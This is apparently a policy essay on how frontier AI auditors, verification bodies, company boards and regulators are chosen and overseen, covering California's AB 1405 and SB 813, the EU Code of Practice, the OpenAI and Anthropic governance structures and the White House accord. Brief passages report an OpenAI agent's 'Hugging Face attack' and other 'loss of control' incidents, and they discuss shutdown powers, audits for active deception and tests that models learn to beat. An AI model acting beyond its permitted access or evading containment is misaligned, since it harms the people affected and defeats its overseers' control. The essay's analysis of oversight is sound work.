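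Her shares are a separate problem. An auditor can't take the job if it has a financial or other interest that would "reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. The law defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, and here the auditor is the firm, Tidewater. A founder's $2 million in OpenAI shares would surely count against the firm, but it's less clear that a junior employee's shares would. The agency can adopt further professional standards, and employees' shares would be a good subject for the first one.

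Tidewater also can't audit a system that it designed or ran for the client. It may accept reasonable pay from OpenAI for the audit, because that isn't a prohibited interest by itself.

An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version forbids individuals to seek or accept a job with the client only "while participating in the audit", so the biologist could apply to OpenAI within days of signing her report. Industry associations including TechCA opposed the 2025 draft, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, though that doesn't establish why the longer ban was dropped.

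People in this field change jobs quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the writers and advisers behind a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but a ban that covers only the months before an audit does not address auditors who join a developer afterwards.

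#### The report and later complaints

In its report, Tidewater must describe the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence, say whether OpenAI followed its own safety standards, and list any material gaps in Tidewater's access. The list of gaps is valuable because it shows readers what the auditor never examined. The law requires Tidewater to give the report to OpenAI, but doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

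Tidewater must keep its evidence for ten years and can't punish employees who report it. If someone reports Tidewater, the agency may investigate, and it can remove Tidewater from the register for a violation after giving written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to recheck any audits itself. Inspectors of financial auditors pull files without waiting for a complaint, and the law would work much better with similar inspections.

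The law treats accounting firms differently. If they follow their profession's rules, it deems them to meet its independence and competence standards, including the 12-month bar, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Accountants have long experience with conflict-of-interest rules, but the board, which knows how to judge financial audits, may struggle to tell whether a firm tested a model's safeguards properly.

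### Designation under SB 813

After a year on the register, Tidewater applies to become an IVO. The enacted SB 813, as published by CalMatters, defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency designates as "having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". In an analysis of an earlier draft, the California State Assembly called IVOs "effectively super-auditors", because they would judge whether a developer had gone beyond minimum compliance.

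This time Tidewater has to submit its qualifications, the tests and methods it proposes to use, and documents that let the agency verify all this. The agency must consider whether Tidewater has staff with enough technical expertise, can assess risks and explain its methods, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. The word "demonstrated" would allow the agency to require an exam with planted faults, but the law doesn't compel it to, so it could also accept a strong set of CVs as sufficient.

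An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't address the more common temptation to please a client who might otherwise hire someone else next year. Pollution auditors in Gujarat gave false readings without such a bonus.

The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers have knowledge the state needs, but they will also be helping to write the rules on who may audit their employers, so the agency should publish who made each suggestion.

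The agency's procedures for ending an IVO's designation must take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, security lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and on funding changes that could affect its independence.

Tidewater may still have no customers, because SB 813 expressly doesn't require a developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Earlier drafts offered developers much more protection. One would have made certification a defence to liability, and a later one would have had courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Dropping these protections was probably right, since a shallow audit could have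 given a developer broad protection, but doing so also removed the main reason for developers to volunteer.

### Which deadlines apply

Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026 and moved several dates forward nine days later.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
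| Ban covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |
| Designate the first IVO | None | None |

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the registry. Mondaq's summary also gives 1 May, but that deadline covers only the IVO criteria. For 13 months after the December deadline, registration will be optional for auditors.

### The November recommendations

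The same order asked for advice on stronger laws. The Government Operations Agency responded with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it. The report only makes recommendations, which do not bind developers or auditors unless the Legislature acts.

The report proposes making the voluntary system compulsory. The state would set baseline standards, and large developers would have to accept independent testing during training, before release and during use. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would need licences. They would turn the state's standards into test procedures, get sufficient access to the models and send regulators their unredacted findings, UA.News reports.

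The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or its technical expertise, according to CalMatters. The expertise condition is particularly useful because an honest team can fall behind the models it tests. The state would still need a way to detect this, such as a regular exam, and enough other IVOs to take over the work.

The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting developers hire them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. METR takes no payment from those companies, so Saurous's remark suggests that changing who pays wouldn't be enough.

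Another proposal would put a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, the state's planned public computing service. This is an odd thing to tax, because the surcharge would make longer audits even more expensive, and the state presumably wants longer audits.

Unlike an audit, the emergency power would let state officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The developer would have to comply immediately. It could ask a court for a temporary injunction, but the order would stand until a judge blocked it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

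Stopping first and arguing in court later makes sense when a few days could matter, provided the court moves quickly. The evidence would often come from an IVO. In the earlier worked example, only 44% of even a good team's alarms were real, so one failed test shouldn't normally count as compelling evidence. Officials would need a second team ready to check the result within a couple of days.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the Legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". He didn't commit in that statement to having the state assign auditors.

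### Illinois, the European Union and Congress

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. Its SB 315, which Ziosi counts among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired, will require yearly independent audits from 2028. California's legislators removed that kind of requirement from SB 53. The Illinois rule guarantees auditors some business, which SB 813 doesn't. The rule's value will depend heavily on who chooses the auditor.

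California's register may not help, because AB 1405 covers audits of compliance with state law and requires auditors to list the California laws they work under. A firm in Oakland that audited a developer only for compliance with Illinois law might not need to register.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to bring in independent external evaluators, in addition to their own testers, for models that could pose the most serious risks. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can try to show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they have to protect confidential information. The Code defines independence much as SB 813 does, but it also excludes evaluators who depend financially on the developer.

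The developer decides who meets these conditions, since it appoints the evaluators, although the EU's AI Office can question the result. A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment. The second is when it looked early for evaluators, for instance through an open call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

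The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are. It could also reward a developer for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The Code calls for appropriate access but describes it only in broad terms, so a developer could offer two weeks and an ordinary user account, which an evaluator might reasonably turn down. Regulators should ask to see the terms of any open call that failed.

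The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress, so nobody qualifies as an auditor under it yet, no official has the power to decide who does, and no developer has to be audited.

### AEF-1 and the four assurance levels

AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but few are available for frontier AI.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published one candidate standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, access and openness about its work. These conditions concern fairness more than ability, so a team could meet all of them and still miss a fault that a better team would find. Staff of Transluce and METR helped write AEF-1, so it reflects what evaluators have learned from working with developers, and it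 also protects evaluators' interests. An evaluator can refuse a job by pointing to the published minimum, which is easier than telling a powerful client that its terms are bad.

Outsiders will find it hard to check whether an evaluator has met AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied the standard to twelve evaluation projects, but the contracts were secret, so it had to judge access and independence from outward signs. A regulator that adopted AEF-1 would need to see the contracts. The paper also found that the standard fitted some projects imperfectly, because it is meant for third-party tests of a developer's systems.

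Brundage and colleagues ask more of the auditor at each of their four levels of assurance.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks, with several versions of one system and some internal information | Run its own tests, review documents and interview key staff. A single small team is enough, with ordinary conflict disclosures |
| 2, moderate | Months, with internal logs, safety documents and staff from several departments | Repeat some of the company's tests and check that the audited model is the one in use. The lead is accredited, has several sources of income and observes waiting periods |
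| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Follow major decisions as they happen, watch for undisclosed training and manage many subcontractors |
| 4, very high | Continuous, including computing hardware and surprise visits | Look for active deception, using several separately chosen teams |

They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A clean report means different things at the two levels. At the first, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, it might confirm that it had repeated the company's own tests and that staff had followed the release rules, though neither auditor could rule out a secret training run.

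The levels would fit well into a law. California could designate Tidewater for first-level audits of biological safeguards and require more staff and experience before it led a second-level audit of a whole company. The present laws don't require an auditor to state any level, so two "covered AI audits" could differ greatly in depth. But the second level calls for accredited auditors, and the accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues want doesn't exist yet.

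### The case for competing verifiers

California's IVOs come from a broader proposal for regulatory markets, made in 2023 by Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. A regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes would lose its licence.

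Private verifiers are attractive because governments are slow to write technical rules and can't easily match the salaries of AI companies. A private verifier can hire a good engineer in a week and replace a test that models have learned to beat. If it finds a method that catches just as many faults in ten days instead of thirty, developers will want to use that verifier, and its competitors will have to improve. Officials would decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the methods to people who know more about them.

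The nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, has promoted a voluntary version. According to Scholl, developers who opted in would receive partial protection from liability. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that the verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political choices about coercion. Scholl doubts this and points out that evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't protected them from politics. He is right about that, although facts can still help an official who wants to use them.

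Several supporters have a stake in the idea, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. Clark's company would be one of the verifiers' customers, and Hadfield was among the four experts who advised on California's November report. Hadfield and Clark's version is tougher than Fathom's in one respect, because their private regulators could impose penalties on a developer. A verifier that can only punish a developer by dropping it as a client loses income each time it does so.

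### Why Scholl expects a race to be lenient

Scholl expects developers to pick fast and cheap verifiers, much as banks picked compliant credit rating agencies. Choosing verifiers for speed is probably a greater danger than choosing them for price. In an earlier invented example, a three-month delay cost a developer $200 million, or about $15 million a week. A verifier who finished in three weeks instead of eight would save that developer about $77 million. An audit at the second assurance level might cost somewhat over $1 million, so the developer could pay a fast verifier ten times as much as a thorough one and still save money.

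The threat of losing a licence is supposed to prevent this, but Scholl argues that penalties come late and are often small, citing a $745,000 fine for an accounting firm that had worked for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Governments have also avoided destroying big accounting firms because so few would remain. A state with four IVOs would face the same problem.

Licensing verifiers by results is even harder when disasters are rare. Suppose the models a strict verifier approves have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those a lenient one approves have a 3% chance. After five years, the strict verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one 86%. Both records would probably be clean, so the state would have no reason to revoke either licence, while the lenient verifier would have attracted most of the customers.

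A market for verifiers would work better for common and visible failures, such as a chatbot that leaks customers' data, because these failures would expose bad verifiers within months. It is least reliable for the catastrophic risks that California's report covers.

### Whether state assignment answers him

If the state assigned verifiers, a developer couldn't choose a lenient one, and a verifier couldn't win work by promising to be quick. This would answer the central part of Scholl's objection, but only if audits were compulsory. Under SB 813 as it stands, a developer that disliked its assigned verifier could decline to be audited. A state that assigned verifiers without requiring audits would mostly be assigning them to the developers that least needed checking.

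Random assignment would end competition for customers, which worries Scholl, but the state could still reward good work, as Gujarat's accuracy bonus did. Each year it might hide faults in test models and give more assignments to the teams that found more of them without reporting faults in clean models. With three IVOs, the best might get half of the next year's audits and the worst a fifth. This would reward teams that invented better tests and take work away from those that skimped on audits, long before a catastrophe exposed them. The yearly exam would have to cover what the state cares about, because verifiers would soon concentrate on whatever it measured.

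The state would also have to set a minimum length for each audit. Otherwise a verifier paid a flat fee could finish in three weeks and take another job, and the developer would welcome the short audit.

Having the state assign IVOs to developers wouldn't fix a shortage of qualified ones. If only three IVOs could test for biological risks, and one had recently helped design the developer's safeguards while another was busy, the state could assign only the third. Developers should be able to object to an assigned IVO because of a conflict of interest or poor security, but not to reject one without giving a reason, because they would reject the strictest.

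It also would not stop a state from being lenient itself. California wants its AI companies to stay, and an official who picked verifiers by hand could choose a lenient one for a developer as easily as the developer could. A public random draw among the qualified IVOs, weighted by their exam results, would make that much harder. But officials would still write the exam and set the standard, so a lenient state could make the whole system lenient without interfering in individual audits.

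## Company boards, trusts and controlling owners

California's AB 1405 requires an auditor to give its report to the developer, and to nobody else. Inside the company, the board of directors has the most power to act on the report.

The evaluator who recommended delaying a January launch by three months can ask for the training records, but the company can refuse. A director can demand them, because Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, gives directors the right to inspect company records for purposes related to their job. The board can also forbid the launch, which the evaluator can only advise against. If the chief executive launches anyway, or lies about the tests, the board can usually dismiss him the same day without asking a court or a regulator.

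### What limits a board

Directors of an ordinary company have to act in the interests of its shareholders, but courts rarely second-guess an honest business decision. A board could defend a three-month delay by arguing that a disaster would ruin the company, but it would have more trouble defending a delay that protected only people with no stake in the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to strike that balance, so a hospital harmed by a reckless launch could not bring such a suit.

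Directors can also face liability for failing to oversee their company. In 2015 three people died after eating ice cream made by Blue Bell, whose board had no food safety committee and didn't require managers to report problems to the board. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A frontier developer's board therefore probably needs some system for learning of dangerous models, though a mediocre one would likely satisfy a court.

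Time is a tighter limit. A five-member safety committee that met for three hours every month would have 180 hours a year between its members, or about 22 working days. METR's team spent 18 person-days on the Hugging Face attack alone and still had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. So directors depend on what managers choose to show them, and Delaware law protects directors who rely on their officers' reports in good faith. A director who knows little about AI has no strong reason to question a reassuring report.

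Whoever elects the directors can usually replace them, so a person who holds most of the votes may soon remove a board that blocks a model they favour.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had almost none of these problems with owners, because it ran the nonprofit that controlled the company and investors had no vote on who served on the board. On 17 November, four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Their announcement said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

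Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of Altman's firing only shortly before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and Sutskever, who now regretted his vote, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, might have collapsed. Altman was back within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

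People involved have given different reasons for the dismissal. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years, that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that he gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever had written a memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He later testified that much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

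Others saw a struggle over who would control the board. Altman had objected to a paper Toner co-wrote that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and she says he then tried to remove her. Reuters reported that researchers had sent the directors a letter warning about a powerful discovery, though other reporting disputed that the directors received it.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. According to the summary, the old board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal.

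Toner's account and WilmerHale's conflict less than they seem to. Perhaps no particular model worried the directors that week, but if they couldn't trust what Altman told them about safety, they couldn't oversee it. That would be a reason to dismiss him even if no product was dangerous.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. Microsoft had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could credibly threaten to continue their work there. The board made this worse by giving employees one vague sentence when they wanted evidence. A board that may need to dismiss a popular chief executive should have a written record it can show to staff, and a successor who has agreed to stay. It should also use smaller powers early, such as imposing a three-month delay, because fewer employees would resign over that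 than over the loss of their boss.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT and can replace them. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so investors still can't vote them out.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the committee can halt a release, and its chair doesn't sit on the company's board. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a user-submitted article on a Chinese news site, the committee had the final say on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September.

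The committee has technical expertise. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how to attack and defend AI models. Paul Christiano, who joined in September, helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback while at OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptable. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that the numbers were subjective. Companies rarely give someone with this view a vote on their releases.

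Both men have ties to the field. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which sells security testing for AI, and METR began as a team at the research centre Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Christiano will understand METR's reports better than most directors, but he may also question them less. The Foundation also has a financial interest, because it held about 26% of the company after the reorganisation. Even a director who owns no shares is running a charity whose wealth depends largely on OpenAI's success.

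The committee's record is hard to judge. California's lawsuit alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the incidents the committee heard about or how it responded. As of 10 September, Kolter hadn't commented publicly on the recent ones. The attack happened before release, so the committee would have had a chance of preventing it only if it had asked months earlier how OpenAI was containing its agents.

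### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its seven co-founders. It began going public on 26 October, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors who buy the shares will have little say over the company.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder still involved has one vote on how to use that share. If a simple majority decides, four founders could control more votes than all the public shareholders together.

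Existing trustees choose new ones. The trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They have no financial stake in the company, while the founders have a very large one of more than 240 million shares each, counting some options. This arrangement separates money from authority better than most companies do, but only for the trustees.

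The trust can't itself dismiss the chief executive or block a model, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to replace some directors, and the new board would then have to give the order. That might work in a dispute lasting months, but a launch ten days away would probably go ahead before the new board could act.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The backgrounds of the known members give this view some support. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan must know a great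 deal about deciding whether a risky product is ready to sell, which is useful, but he already has a demanding full-time job. Neither man could easily tell whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good.

Anthropic's management also helps choose its overseers. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq does not require Anthropic's nominating committee to be independent. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs the board and sits on that committee.

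### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has relied on internal councils. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) notes that version 2.0 of the laboratory's safety framework named three of them, and that version 3.0 replaced the names with an "appropriate governance function". One of the three, the AGI Safety Council, has been led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and an authority on advanced AI. But council members work for the company, which normally pays senior staff partly in shares, and management can reorganise a council whenever it likes. Outsiders also can't tell from the new wording whether the councils still review models.

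Mark Zuckerberg holds roughly 60% of the votes at Meta, so he can elect every director. Most of the directors are business executives, and Meta pays them partly in shares. In its framework, Meta promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, and it leaves that decision to senior managers.

SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, bought xAI in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's framework described its governance in very little detail, so the public can't tell whether any xAI director has both the expertise and the standing to challenge Musk.

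A founder's control matters most when the founder wants to launch and a director doesn't. The director can object and resign, but can't expect to win a vote that the founder is determined to reverse.

| Body | Who appoints its members | AI or safety expertise | Financial interest | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board, which picks its own successors | Strong | The Foundation owns a large stake | Yes |
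| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Intended for some trustees | None | Only by changing the board |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Management | Strong, at least on the AGI Safety Council | Members are employees | Unclear since the framework changed |
| Meta's board | Zuckerberg, in effect | Mostly business experience | Shares | Yes, unless he replaces the directors |
| xAI's parent, SpaceX | Musk, in effect | Little public detail | Musk is the main owner | Yes, unless he replaces the directors |

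### The White House accord

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised that each company would have an independent board committee for AI safety. The promise is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the one-page agreement they signed with President Trump on 29 September. It has four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, with attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats.
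2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

Sending auditors' findings to the board is sensible, because the board can overrule the chief executive. But the National Law Review notes that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, how to test a model, whether anyone must publish the results and what the committee must do about a serious finding. No agency supervises the companies, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies will develop the standards themselves at regular meetings, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

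The word "independent" also needs a definition. Under stock exchange rules, a director can count as independent even if she owns shares in the company and owes her seat to its founder, as long as she has no other significant ties to the company. Three directors chosen by Zuckerberg could therefore form a committee at Meta that counts as independent.

The committee's mandate also sets no deadline for fixing problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the clause, under which the committee is to "ensure any issues identified are remediated". A company could therefore launch a model in January, fix its safeguards in June and claim to have complied.

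The signatories agreed to the first deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. They are to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work before there are any standards for them to check. The committee has the softest deadline, although it is the only layer with power over the chief executive.

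### How the companies' own frameworks score

Most of the signatories had promised little about their boards before the accord. Stelling and colleagues, then at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion on a seven-level scale from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher initially assessed governance, and two others reviewed the assessment.

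On board risk committees, OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less.

| Company | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 12% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 15% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% | 16% |

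The scores measure what companies wrote in one document, and a company can behave better or worse than its document. Meta's board has long had an audit and risk committee, but Meta gets almost no credit for it because the safety framework doesn't give the committee a clear role. Anthropic's score comes from its May 2025 policy and doesn't count the safety and risk committee in its IPO filing. OpenAI scored 90% because its framework clearly gives a committee the power to demand reports and the board the power to reverse decisions, but the score doesn't show whether anyone has used those powers well.

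A low score still matters, because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise it never made. Governance was also where companies could most easily have improved. A company that adopted its peers' best published provision on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, while the median score was 20%. Companies seem to have no good excuse for lacking a board committee, since setting one up doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

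### Internal audit that reports to the board

OpenAI's scores of 90% and 0% suggest a practical weakness in its framework, which gives directors strong powers but no internal auditors to check what management tells them.

An internal audit function checks whether a company's controls work and reports directly to the board. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out how it could operate at a frontier developer. A chief audit executive would propose a plan of what to examine, and the board would approve it. The auditors could then work at three levels:

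- At the model level, they might rerun a test of whether safeguards block dangerous requests.
- At the system level, they might check that someone reads the logs when an agent behaves strangely.
- At the governance level, they might check whether the board committee saw the test results before it approved a launch.

Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and stay useful for longer, though a company can follow its approval process perfectly and still approve a bad model. System audits may be the best place to start, because ordinary security and IT auditors already have many of the skills. Such an auditor might well have noticed that nobody at Anthropic was checking the company's own test records for signs of break-ins.

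Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about three would be released between annual audits, so checks tied to launches or serious incidents make more sense than a fixed yearly schedule.

Internal auditors can usually see more than outsiders and need less time to learn how the company works. But they are employees, with colleagues to please and often shares to protect. Gomez and colleagues favour combining an in-house chief auditor with outside specialists, which helps with both skill and independence. It would help more if the board committee, not the chief executive, hired the chief auditor, set her pay and had to approve any dismissal.

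This arrangement would suit OpenAI or Anthropic better than Meta or xAI, because the founders of Meta and xAI can replace the directors to whom the auditor would report. Publishing her main findings or sending them to a regulator would give her some protection at those two companies. The accord's internal teams could become audit functions of this kind. But the accord doesn't say who can dismiss each team's head, so a company could give that power to the executive whose launch she is checking.

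## Government regulators and political appointees

A founder who holds most of a company's votes can replace a director who blocks a launch, but not a government regulator. Public officials can also have powers that evaluators and directors lack.

Government regulators can have the power to compel evidence. The European Union's AI Act lets the EU AI Office demand documents from a developer, test its models, ask for their source code, and fine the developer if it refuses.

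Governments can also work with classified information. Someone testing whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon needs to know which details matter, and many of those details are classified. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that large-scale work with classified material is hard for private companies, and impossible with some of the most sensitive material. They add that much biological testing needs no security clearance, because it covers ordinary skills such as working out why an experiment failed.

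A government can also bind every developer with the same order, including those that would never have volunteered. But the main government bodies that test AI differ a lot in how many of these powers they have.

### How three government bodies compare

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have no legal power over developers. They test models because companies let them. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator with legal powers, but it could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, so it has little record to judge.

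The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The pay figures below come from the British institute's 2025 job adverts and from the ordinary American and European pay scales.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand evidence, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
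| Size | Over 100 technical staff, about $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Over 125 staff in 2025, many of them not testers |
| How it chooses people | Civil service competition | Federal hiring, with a politically chosen director | Commission recruitment, often on fixed contracts |
| Pay | About £65,000 to £145,000 a year | Mostly below $200,000 a year | From about €4,000 a month for specialists, before allowances |
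| Conflict rules | Staff declare interests and may need approval for later jobs | Working on a matter that affects one's own finances is a crime without a waiver | Staff withdraw where they have a personal interest and report new jobs for two years after leaving |

British law requires the civil service to hire on merit after fair and open competition, and the UK's AI Security Institute has recruited from industry under this rule. Geoffrey Irving, for example, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became its research director. The institute's lack of power may even help a little, since developers can speak more openly to testers who can't fine them.

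A scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts advises the EU's AI Office. The Commission selects them for their expertise, and they must be independent of every AI provider. The panel can formally alert the office that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, but the office decides how to respond. The office can therefore hire a former OpenAI engineer who knows how training works and still hear from experts with no such ties. However, the independence rule excludes developers' current employees, who often know the newest systems best.

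### Hiring from industry and the risk of capture

Experienced researchers at frontier developers often earn several times the highest salary in the table. The US government launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit technical staff, but it had brought in only ten people by the following June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

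CAISI couldn't hire many experts at its present size even if they all applied. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers. Stein and colleagues very roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI, as it does for nuclear safety.

Hiring people from AI companies is the obvious solution, but it can contribute to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A rule may be worth millions to each company and only a few cents to each voter, so the companies put far more effort into influencing it. Even without bribes, officials who rely on a company for information, used to work there and hope to return may come to see most problems its way.

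The evidence on officials who move to industry is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally pursued tougher cases, perhaps to show off their skills.

I think the prospect of an industry job affects government testers and officials differently, mostly because employers want different things from them. A tester who hopes to run security at Anthropic can impress the company by breaking its safeguards, while an official who hopes to become its lobbyist has more reason to be agreeable. Restrictions on later jobs should therefore be strictest for people who decide on releases and lighter for those who only run tests.

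With so few experts, the same people will keep moving between AI companies and the government. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and joined OpenAI's board in 2026. Nothing suggests he did anything improper. But a rule strict enough to prevent such a career would have deprived the government of one of the best-qualified people it ever hired for the job.

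### Federal review of model releases

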